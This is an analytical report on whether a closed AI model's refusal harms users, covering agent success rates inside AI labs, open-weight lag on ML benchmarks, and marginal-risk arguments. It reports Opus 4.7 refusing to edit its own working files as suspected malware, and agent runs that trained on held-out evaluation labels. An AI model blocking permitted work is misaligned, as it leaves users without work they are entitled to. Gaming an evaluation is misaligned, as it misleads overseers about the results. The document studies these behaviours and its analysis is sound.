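The rate varies greatly by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own examples with others from the same study, reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories are broader than others.

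| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

The moderation team could more safely leave an agent to watch the loss curve than to do the rest of the job. Launching the run and building the test that decides whether the model is good enough are among the tasks that agents at OpenAI most often fail to do alone.

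OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks at the bottom of the table, their average success rate on an even mix is 52%. If researchers learn to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

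The method has other possible sources of error. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Those could easily include subtle failures, such as a training run that finishes with a good but unreliable score. In the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

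OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. According to iXBT, 101 people responded. In two separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount.

If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, giving up 40% of the people would make sense only if the agents made the rest at least 1.67 (1/0.6) times as productive. The break-even factor is probably lower for research teams, since a tenth person usually adds less than the second. If output grew with the square root of headcount, the factor would be 1.29.

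Those factors depend on what the researchers would use instead, which OpenAI's summary of the survey doesn't specify. A researcher who imagined writing all code by hand would offer far more than one who imagined switching to Kimi K3. The answers therefore can't be read as the value of frontier agents over open-weight ones, or even over no AI.

In a smaller OpenAI poll that did specify an alternative, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This is strong evidence that the researchers value the new model highly. But the poll's alternative is weaker than the real one, because a team without the new model today could use an open-weight model much more capable than anything available in 2024.

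### Inside Anthropic

By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured tasks ran without human oversight. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings and might overrate work done by similar models.

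The share also differs from the gain in speed. If it is a share of working time, supervising Claude takes no time and Claude doesn't help with the other 74%, then Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Supervision takes time, which lowers the figure, but Claude surely helps with some of the other work, which raises it.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn examining internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

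According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the causes are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't verify METR's reasoning.

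### A trial between closed and open-weight models

None of these studies randomly assigned engineers to a closed or an open-weight model. In its trials, METR allowed or forbade AI on ordinary software projects, and in its survey it asked people to imagine having no AI at all. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with those who hadn't. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures do cover machine learning work, but each company measured its own closed models.

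The studies can at most set an upper limit on a closed model's marginal contribution. The team can always work without AI, so that contribution can't exceed the model's uplift over no AI. If the best closed model makes an engineer 1.25 times as fast and an open-weight one makes her 1.15 times as fast, switching from the open-weight model to the closed one cuts her task time by 8%. A trial would have to be large to detect that difference.

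Such a study would need two groups of tasks, one done with the best closed model and one with the best open-weight model. Every engineer would do tasks in both groups, with the model for each task chosen at random, so that differences in skill between engineers largely cancel out. Because nobody would have to work without AI, the study would avoid much of the trouble METR had with recruitment. Both models should run in the same harness with their names hidden, and each engineer should have a day to practise with both. The engineers' machines would also have to block other AI services.

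The tasks should be fixed in advance and take about four hours each. For example, an engineer might fine-tune a small model to write convincing product complaints in the style of a particular forum, which resembles the moderation team's job but is harmless enough that the closed model shouldn't refuse. In another task, the engineer might get a training script and an excellent test score, and have to find out why the score is wrong. The data should be private so that the models haven't already trained on it.

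The main outcome would be the time an engineer needs to reach a set score on test data hidden from both the engineer and the model. The researchers would need to count attempts that never reach the score, or a model that fails quickly would look fast. They should also record the total cost, and separate the engineer's working time from the hours the agent runs alone, because a team pays different prices for the two.

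The number of tasks depends on how much task times vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly:

**tasks needed = 31 × σ² / δ²**

σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time, after adjusting for the forecast. δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the times with the two models. If the interval from METR's first trial is a 95% one, its width implies a σ of about 0.62.

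| Time saved by the closed model | Tasks needed | Engineers, at eight tasks each | Wages at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,600 | 575 | $2.8 million |
| 10% | 1,100 | 138 | $660,000 |
| 20% | 240 | 30 | $144,000 |
| 30% | 95 | 12 | $57,000 |

Detecting the 8% difference in the example would take about 1,700 tasks, twice as many as in METR's second trial. Using fixed tasks should reduce the number needed, because the researchers could compare engineers who did the same task with different models. If that halved σ, a trial would need about 270 tasks instead of 1,100 to detect a 10% saving. Processor time and model fees would add to the cost.

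Even the cheaper version would take months to organise, and developers might release better models of both kinds before it finished. The researchers would have to keep using the original two models throughout, since replacing one midway would mix two comparisons.

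## How far open-weight models trail on machine learning tasks

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence comes from giving closed and open-weight models the same tests. Researchers often report the difference as a lag in months, which is easier to picture than a gap in points but takes more assumptions to calculate.

### From scores to months

To find the lag, take the score of the best open-weight model today and look up when a closed model first reached it:

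**lag = today's date − date when a closed model first reached the best open-weight score**

Epoch AI's capabilities index provides an example:

| Model | Type | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
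| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Closed models first reached Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro, as GPT-5 had fallen short of it. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, a lag of five months, which would grow each day until a better open-weight model appeared. On its release date, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by about 6 points.

The highest score among closed models rises in steps, so a tiny difference in an open-weight model's score can change the lag by months. With GLM-5.1 as the best open-weight model, the lag on 19 April would be more than eight months, counted from the release of GPT-5, which scored 0.06 points more. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.1 points more, the lag would have been counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release and would have been five months. Epoch gives GLM-5.1 a range of 147.55 to 157.07, which is far too wide for such a small difference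 in score to mean anything.

Epoch allows for this uncertainty by resampling its benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Epoch calculated the lag this way for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and it averaged four months. An earlier Epoch analysis found an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

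The 5% rule can count an open-weight model as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. The average gap in scores, which doesn't depend on the rule, was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The six-month figure is probably the one to use for estimating how old a closed model must be for an open-weight model to outscore it.

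### Why another method finds a longer lag

An analysis posted in May 2026 covered 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long the first open-weight model took to cross each one after the first closed model had. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

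Based on about 110 of these delays, open-weight models currently trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The difference between public and private benchmarks explains part of the disagreement with Epoch, whose index combines both. Open-weight developers may train more heavily on material that resembles public tests. Epoch warns that this may make its estimate too low.

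The benchmark method also requires an open-weight model to cross a threshold outright, whereas Epoch's main estimate accepts a plausible tie. When one release crosses several thresholds at once, the benchmark method includes the delay for each, even if closed models passed the lowest one long ago. Epoch uses only the highest level the open-weight model has reached.

The lag measured on private benchmarks is longer, but poor hosting may exaggerate it. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, to keep the questions away from the developers, and a badly hosted model scores lower.

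Neither method gives much information about machine learning engineering. Epoch AI now calculates its index from 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, creative writing, advanced mathematics and the use of desktop software. Only two, PostTrainBench and WeirdML, consist entirely of machine learning work, although METR's time horizons are based partly on such work. A model could do much worse at machine learning than at everything else without its index score changing much.

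### WeirdML: small, unusual datasets

In *WeirdML*, a benchmark created by Håvard Tveit Ihle, a language model has to write a program that trains a model on an unfamiliar dataset. In one task, each example is a set of 512 points. Some of the points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The program has to learn to identify the shape from 1,000 examples. In another task, it has to learn to recognise handwritten digits from only 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones.

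Each program can run for two minutes on a graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. The language model can submit five programs, of which the best counts, and it receives the output and test accuracy of each of the first four. The final score is an average over 17 tasks, normally with at least five runs of each. Ihle has published the details of only six tasks, which makes contamination less likely than in the Kaggle competitions.

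In the summer of 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML to measure how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, they still hadn't matched o1. DeepSeek-R1 had come closest, and newer Qwen, Kimi and GLM models had only matched it.

The delay hadn't ended, so eleven months was a minimum. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they rest on a handful of models.

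| Model | Type | Release | WeirdML score | Score in a coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 84.9% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | April 2026 | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| o1 | Closed | December 2024 | About 43% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | November 2025 | 42.1% | – |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from *Agentic WeirdML*, which tested no open-weight models. The figure for o1 comes from Ihle, who said a score of 43.2% is comparable to o1's. The news site Aigazine reported the result for Kimi K2 Thinking. Based on that result and Ihle's comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking came out roughly 11 months behind o1. It ranked second among open-weight models, after OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out in August 2025. If gpt-oss-120b only just matched o1, open-weight models reached o1's level about eight months after the full model's release, or 11 months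 after the preview's.

Epoch's index of general capability puts those two open-weight models in the opposite order, with Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.6 and gpt-oss-120b at 140.8. But gpt-oss-120b also passed more often on RE-Bench, by 12% to 5%, so a team that chose between them using the index might have picked the model that was worse at machine learning engineering.

An 11-month lag is long for this kind of work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task the best models can handle doubles about every five months. At that rate, when the best open-weight models can handle one-hour tasks, the best closed models can handle tasks of about four and a half hours. All ten models that it lists as having successively taken the lead, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, are closed.

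### Seven training problems on one graphics card

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser et al., 2026) tests agents on seven common machine learning problems, including classifying images, forecasting electricity data and predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. The agent gets working training code and has 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 processor, without internet access, to improve the result. It must train its models from scratch, except in the segmentation task (labeling every pixel in an image), where it is given two pretrained networks.

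Each agent made five attempts at each problem. The overall score is the average improvement on the starting code:

**improvement = (agent's score − starting score) / starting score**

The sign is reversed for measures where lower is better. The table gives the overall improvement and four of the seven tasks.

| Model | Type | Harness | Overall | Image accuracy | Segmentation | Text accuracy | Language model's loss (lower is better) | Failed runs out of 35 |
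|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Claude Code | 30.2% | 69.0% | 0.81 | 92.1% | 2.09 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | Claude Code | 29.3% | 68.1% | 0.83 | 92.1% | 2.23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Codex | 28.7% | 66.4% | 0.79 | 93.2% | 2.10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Claude Code | 28.1% | 66.2% | 0.80 | 92.1% | 2.18 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | OpenCode | 23.3% | 59.3% | 0.73 | 89.5% | 2.17 | 0 |
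| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | OpenCode | 19.0% | 60.2% | 0.60 | 89.7% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Closed | OpenCode | 18.8% | 56.1% | 0.63 | 89.7% | 2.30 | 2 |
| Starting code | – | – | – | 34.3% | 0.66 | 79.3% | 3.44 | – |

Opus 4.7 leads Kimi K2.6 by about 7 points overall. More than four-fifths of that lead comes from the two image tasks. The two models are nearly tied on the molecule problem and on predicting forest types from a table.

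The harness could explain some of the lead. The three models run in OpenCode took the bottom three places, and one of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, is closed. There is no run of Opus 4.7 in OpenCode or of Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the model.

The models appear from their logs to differ in judgement. Qwen 3.6 Plus ran the most experiments and came last. On the molecule problem, it once ran 36 training programs, all variations on one design. Opus 4.7 ran the fewest experiments, tried several designs and moved on when one stopped improving.

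Six of the 245 runs produced no valid result, and none of the six used an open-weight model. In three runs, Claude models broke the output rules by saving their work in a form that the scoring program couldn't load. Bugs in Qwen's code caused two more failures. In early tests, Opus 4.7 had sometimes mistaken its own working files for possible malware and declined to edit them. Kampa and colleagues added a note to every model's instructions explaining that the files belonged to the agent, but Opus 4.7 still refused once, which caused the sixth failure.

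The averages in the table exclude failed runs, so they overstate how well models with failed runs did. If Opus 4.7's refusal counted as leaving the starting code unchanged, its overall improvement would fall from 30.2% to 27.3%, below GPT-5.5 but still ahead of Kimi K2.6.

Kimi K2.6 trailed the best closed models by at least two and a half months, because it didn't match Opus 4.6, which had come out that much earlier. The study tested no older closed model that Kimi might have matched, so the results don't set a maximum for the lag.

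### How much identical runs differ

Five attempts per problem is more than many benchmarks allow, but the same agent's results can vary a lot between attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation by giving agents the same task hundreds of times. The task was to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was ROC-AUC, the measure used in the bird competition, on a million flights the agents never saw.

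One experiment combined three harnesses with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The starting program scored 0.715, and the combinations averaged between 0.736 and 0.746. Runs of a single combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.011, slightly more than the difference between the best and worst averages.

In a repeat of the test, the larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash, a difference far too large to be luck over 294 runs that followed the rules. But a team that tried each model once would still have a 28% chance of seeing Flash score higher.

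The sample-size formula from the proposed trial of engineers applies here too. It gave the total for both models, so each model needs about half that number:

**runs of each model = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²**

With a standard deviation of 0.0104 and a difference of 0.0091, that comes to 21.

| Comparison | Difference | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 21 |
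| The same two models, scored on flights from a later year | 0.0027 | 82 |
| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

By the same formula, five runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. In Kampa and colleagues' study, Opus 4.7 leads Kimi K2.6 by that much on three of the seven tasks: the two image tasks and language modelling. On the other four, the models could be equal or either could be somewhat better.

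Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, so a benchmark doesn't need 21 runs of every task to compare two models. But the moderation team has only one task, so a couple of trial runs with each model wouldn't show which is better at it unless the difference was very large.

Repeating a run a few times is more useful for getting a good result than for choosing a model. If a team ran one combination three times and kept the best valid program, its typical score would rise by 0.008, almost as much as from switching to the larger model. At list prices without discounts for repeated text, the larger model cost 13 to 19 times as much per run, depending on the harness.

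The team would have to check the programs before choosing one. Ten of the 312 runs in the main test, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the data rules, for example by training on the labelled flights meant for evaluation.

### Which way the testing conditions push the gap

Elicitation causes a different kind of error, which more runs won't remove. Every comparison between open and closed models depends on how well the testers drew out each model's abilities, and their mistakes favour open models in some cases and closed models in others.

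| Testing condition | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| The open-weight model runs in a harness tuned for closed models | Makes it too large |
| A hosting company runs the open-weight model badly | Makes it too large |
| Testers try more settings for the closed model and keep the best score | Makes it too large |
| Safeguards make the closed model refuse or fall back to a weaker one | Makes it too small |
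| The closed model stops before its time is up | Makes it too small |
| The developer hasn't released its best closed model | Makes it too small |

A harness can greatly change the gap between two models. In the WeirdML results above, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 8.5 points when neither can explore the data before writing programs. When both can explore the data and test their code, each in its own developer's harness, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. If testers had given only one model a harness, they would have measured mostly the effect of the harness.

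A shared harness may still suit one model better, as happened on PaperBench. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised the score by 0.015 in a harness called pi and by about 0.006 in the other two. A fairer comparison would use several harnesses and take each model's best score, with the same number of attempts for each model.

Epoch's index uses each model's best score across settings. Its data include at least six settings for Claude Opus 4.6, among them several limits on how long it can think, but only one or two for many open-weight models. The best of six noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of one, even if the models are equally good.

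GPT-5.5 used only about half its allotted time in Kampa and colleagues' test. It often combined several small models and stopped once it got a good result. Instructions to keep going might have raised its score, though perhaps not by much.

The effect of safeguards on a score is harder to classify as an error. Refusals and fallbacks make a score understate what the model can do, as they did for Fable 5 on PaperBench, but the lower score is the fair one for a customer such as the moderation team. Testers should report scores with and without safeguards when they can.

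### Is the lag longer for machine learning work?

In the summer of 2025, open-weight models probably trailed closed models by more on machine learning tasks than they did in general. A Qwen3 model released that July scored 145.8 on Epoch's index, well above o1. Closed models had first reached that score in April with o3, so the general lag was a little over three months. On WeirdML, the Qwen3 models were still behind o1, and the lag there was at least 11 months.

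Most of WeirdML's tasks are private, and open-weight models trail by longer on private benchmarks of every kind. The extra months they trail on WeirdML may therefore be due to unfamiliar questions rather than to machine learning itself.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't point to a longer lag. Kimi K2.6 was at least two and a half months behind on the seven training problems, which is consistent with the five months in the index example. On PostTrainBench, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did better than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had come out two months earlier. On the easier Kaggle competitions, open-weight models were within one medal of GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests are all public, so they may understate the lag.

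A reasonable guess for mid-2026 is that open-weight models are about as far behind on well-defined machine learning tasks as they are in general, which is four to six months on public tests and perhaps twice that on unfamiliar ones. The data support this only weakly, because Epoch's estimate ends in May, before GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out, and no study measures both lags with the same models and harnesses.

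WeirdML's hidden tasks could provide a better estimate of the lag at little cost. Running GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on them alongside a series of older closed models would show which of the older models they match, and the difference in release dates would give the lag. In a coding harness, each attempt at a task cost about $5 with GPT-5.5 and $9 with Opus 4.7, so five attempts at all 17 tasks would cost roughly $450 to $770 per model at those prices.

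## What it costs to replace the best model

Suppose the moderation team can't get help from the best closed model. It can ask another company's closed model, use an open-weight model, or hire an engineer to work either alone or with an open-weight model. The team's loss depends on how good the best of these options is, because it can ignore the others.

The table shows what each might achieve for $3,000. All the scores are invented. Those for the open-weight agent and the engineer without AI come from the example at the start, in which the closed model scored 65 for the same money.

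| Alternative | Score | Loss if it were the only alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's closed model | 62 | 3 |
| Open-weight agent | 59 | 6 |
| Engineer without AI | 60 | 5 |
| Engineer with an open-weight agent | 64 | 1 |

The team loses one point, although a benchmark that compared only the closed and open-weight agents would show a loss of six. If the team couldn't find an engineer, it would lose three. If an engineer would have worked with the closed model too, the fair comparison is between the same engineer with each model. If that engineer and the closed model would have scored 67 together, the loss is three points.

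Another company's closed model is the easiest alternative to try. It may also refuse, though other developers' models usually didn't in the small test described at the start. An open-weight model can be a better replacement. In Prime Intellect's speedrun test, someone whose request Fable 5 refused would have done better with the open-weight Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users can run open-weight models on their own hardware and keep sensitive data to themselves, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out. Scores don't measure this advantage, but it might matter to the moderation team, because the team's training data consists of removed messages written by private individuals.

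Benchmarks rarely test an engineer working with an open-weight model, and METR says tests of people working with AI are difficult to organise. Researchers can run a new model through a benchmark within days, but they have to recruit and pay engineers, who would already know a problem if they attempted it a second time. RE-Bench's 71 expert attempts cost METR roughly $130,000 at the prices given earlier, and a test of engineers with AI would need new attempts for every new model.

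The expert scores on RE-Bench and PaperBench come closest to such a test, because those experts could use the chatbots of the time. But neither study compared them with similar experts who had no chatbots.

### When a failure costs one more attempt

Suppose the attempts at a job are independent and a quick test shows whether each one worked. The average number of attempts needed for one success is then:

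**attempts per success = 1 / success rate**

On the easier Kaggle competitions, GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% and the best open-weight models in 72.7%. If we treat these as success rates per attempt, a success takes an average of 1.29 attempts with Sol and 1.38 with the open-weight models. At the same price per attempt, a success would cost about 6% more with an open-weight model, so one that costs about 6% less per attempt would cancel the difference.

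A team that wants to be 99% sure of at least one success has to plan for four attempts with either model.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Du and colleagues report how often each model beat the median human entrant, which is easier than winning a medal. Kimi K3 did so in 95.5% of the competitions and Sol in 90.9%. A team that only needed to beat the median would need about 5% fewer attempts with Kimi K3 than with Sol. Both gaps amount to one competition out of 22, so neither is reliable.

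A larger weakness of the calculation is that a medal rate can hide big differences between competitions. An open-weight model might win a medal on every attempt in 16 of them and never in the other six. A team whose job resembled one of those six would need a different model or an engineer.

### When one mistake spoils the project

Now suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which builds on the one before, and a single unnoticed mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent:

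**chance of finishing = (reliability of one step)^(number of steps)**

In an invented example, the closed model completes each step of a 20-step project correctly 95% of the time, and the open-weight model 90%. The closed model then finishes 36% of projects correctly and the open-weight model 12%. A team that started again after every failure would need an average of 2.8 attempts with the closed model and 8.2 with the open-weight one. The five-point difference per step is about the same size as the medal gap, but it nearly triples the number of attempts.

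Most of that extra work comes from finding mistakes too late. If a test followed every step, an agent could repeat only the steps that failed. It would then need 21.1 single-step attempts with the closed model and 22.2 with the open-weight one, again about 6% more.

An engineer can supply some of those tests. If she caught and fixed half of the open-weight agent's mistakes, its effective reliability would rise from 90% to 95%, and it would finish as many projects as the closed model does alone. Checking each of the 20 steps for 15 minutes would take her five hours and cost $750 at $150 an hour.

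Mistakes in real projects tend to cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood the goal may get many steps wrong. This makes the fall in completion rates less steep. In the extreme case, where an agent gets either every step right or every step wrong, the two models would finish 95% and 90% of projects. But Sol's lead over Kimi K3 was much wider on the open scientific problems, which require long stretches of unsupervised work, than on the Kaggle competitions.

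Many training projects resemble the Kaggle case. The moderation team can try different training settings for its filter and compare them on labelled messages within the hour. An engineer who speeds up a kernel can test whether it still gives the right answers. According to METR, improvements to post-training, to elicitation and to the efficiency of running finished models often take few resources to verify.

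Pretraining a large model is closer to the chain of 20 steps. Someone has to collect the text, remove duplicates, choose the network, spread the run over many machines, keep it going, and then post-train and test the result. A fault in the text may go unnoticed until the run has used up its budget. Companies first test changes on small models, which lets them check part of the chain, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

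Retrying helps with only part of the work on the team's message writer. It won't reveal a near-copy in the held-out set, but once the data is sound, moderators can judge each version of the model and the team can try again.

### When engineering isn't the bottleneck

A better engineer, human or AI, makes little difference when a project is waiting for something else. Suppose each training run occupies the team's only processor for ten hours. An agent that takes an hour to prepare each run completes a run every 11 hours. An agent six times as fast completes one every 10 hours and 10 minutes, only 8% more often. If the slower agent can prepare the next run during the current one, the faster agent completes runs no more often.

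In large projects, computing can cost even more relative to an engineer's time. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours to train, worth about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. A year of an engineer's time costs about $300,000 at METR's hourly rate, or 5% of that, so hiring one more engineer because a closed model refused to help would add little to the developer's total cost.

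Scarce computing power makes good judgement more valuable, because each badly chosen experiment wastes some of it. Experiments accounted for most of the cost of METR's speedrun agents, and in Kampa and colleagues' study, the model that ran the fewest experiments did best. So when computing power is the limit, a model may still be worth a lot extra if it picks better experiments, but little if it only writes code faster.

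Too little data can also limit the results. If only 30 of the messages the team has collected contain the site's newest slang, better training code won't teach a model the expressions missing from those messages. Collecting messages for another month would probably help more than using a better AI model to write the code.

Producing versions faster doesn't speed up testing. If the moderators can judge 300 messages a day and testing a version takes 100 messages, they can test three versions a day. An agent that produced 30 versions of the message writer a day would leave 27 untested.

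### Does one refusal make a difference?

Some people argue that a model's refusal achieves nothing because someone with bad intentions will use another model. They say the refusal mainly inconveniences people with good reasons for asking, such as the moderation team.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about whole companies in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company warns that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its chance to do safety research.

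The argument holds only if the substitute is nearly as good. That is plausible for a job where replacing the model means 6% more attempts, but much less plausible for a chain of 20 unchecked steps, where going from 95% to 90% reliability per step would eliminate two-thirds of the successes.

The user also loses more when several developers refuse. Suppose that for $1,000 the best closed model scores 60, two rivals' closed models score 59 and 58, and an open-weight model scores 54. If only the best model's developer refuses, the user loses one point. If the first rival refuses as well, the user loses two points, and if all three refuse, six. If only one of the rivals refuses, the user loses nothing, because the best model is still available. Developers who each considered only the effect of their own refusal would therefore see little reason to refuse, even though refusing together could have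 a much larger effect.

One way out is for each developer to commit on condition that the others do the same. Anthropic has adopted some commitments of this kind, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are also following its recommendations for the industry. But if developers refused jointly, the moderation team would lose six points too.

Another reply is that engineers can also refuse or report a project. The moderation team can explain to a new engineer why it wants a model that writes insults, while someone planning to flood the site with abuse would have to lie or find a willing accomplice. If each engineer has a 10% chance of reporting a harmful project, a project that needs five engineers has a 41% chance of being reported. With a capable agent, the same project might need only one engineer, and the chance would drop to 10%. If the agent refuses, more people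 who could report the project have to be involved, although an engineer who sees only an ordinary-looking part of the code may have nothing to report.

Delay and expense deter some people even when a substitute would work. Suppose 100 people would spend $1,000 to build an abusive message writer, but only 40 of them would spend $3,000. If the only substitute costs $3,000, the other 60 give up. Those 60 are the people with the least money or patience, so they are as likely to include a volunteer moderator as a casual troll, but they probably don't include a determined abuser.

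Open-weight models weaken all of these replies. Kapoor and colleagues point out that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can stop distributing them but can't revoke existing copies, which users can share. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. If every closed model in the example refused, the user would still score 54 with an open-weight model, and no later agreement between developers could lower that score.

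But the score could rise, because retraining can add skill as well as remove refusals. Du and colleagues nearly doubled a small open-weight model's medal rate by retraining it after its release. As downloadable agents improve, a harmful project also needs fewer engineers who might report it.

Kapoor and colleagues mention expertise and the cost of computing as practical barriers to using a downloaded model, and the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own. Someone who rents that hardware from a company that hosts models can't hide which model they are using, so the developer and the host could cooperate to monitor misuse. Users sometimes find ways around the safeguards on closed models, and those who do don't need an open-weight substitute.

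### Marginal risk

The same problem arises in the debate about whether developers should release model weights. Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the additional risk to society compared with a stated reference point, such as existing technology or closed models. Unlike a model's marginal contribution, which measures what one user gains from it, marginal risk also depends on how well everyone else can defend against what that user does with the model.

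Their framework has six steps. The table applies them to a closed model that would help anyone build an abusive message writer.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone floods a discussion site with insults that its filter misses |
| Existing risk | People already write abuse by hand, and anyone can download a model that never refuses |
| Existing defences | Filters, moderators and limits on new accounts |
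| Evidence of marginal risk | The closed model might make six more messages in every 100 convincing, on a budget of $1,000 |
| Ease of defending | The site can train its filter on messages from the same kind of model |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Nobody knows whether abusers would also hire an engineer, or how soon open-weight models will improve |

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and found that only one covered all six steps. They conclude that the other six studies can't by themselves establish an increased risk, but they don't conclude that those studies were wrong.

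They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for tools that search software for security flaws, partly because attackers and defenders both had such tools already. They considered the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop, and neither existing defences nor likely new ones seemed adequate.

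The cybersecurity judgement dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra is closed, so its release doesn't by itself make open models riskier. But anyone now assessing an open release has to consider a kind of model that didn't exist in 2024.

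Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. It also doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of yet.

Comparing each new model only with the latest rival can also hide how risk accumulates. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, every developer can truthfully call its own marginal risk small, yet the total risk rises by 63%. A developer that always makes this comparison may never find a reason to hold back.

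### Marginal risk in developers' policies

OpenAI has written the idea into its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have stronger safeguards once a model reaches a High or Critical level in certain areas, which include AI self-improvement. A section headed "Marginal risk" deals with the possibility that another developer releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

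- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

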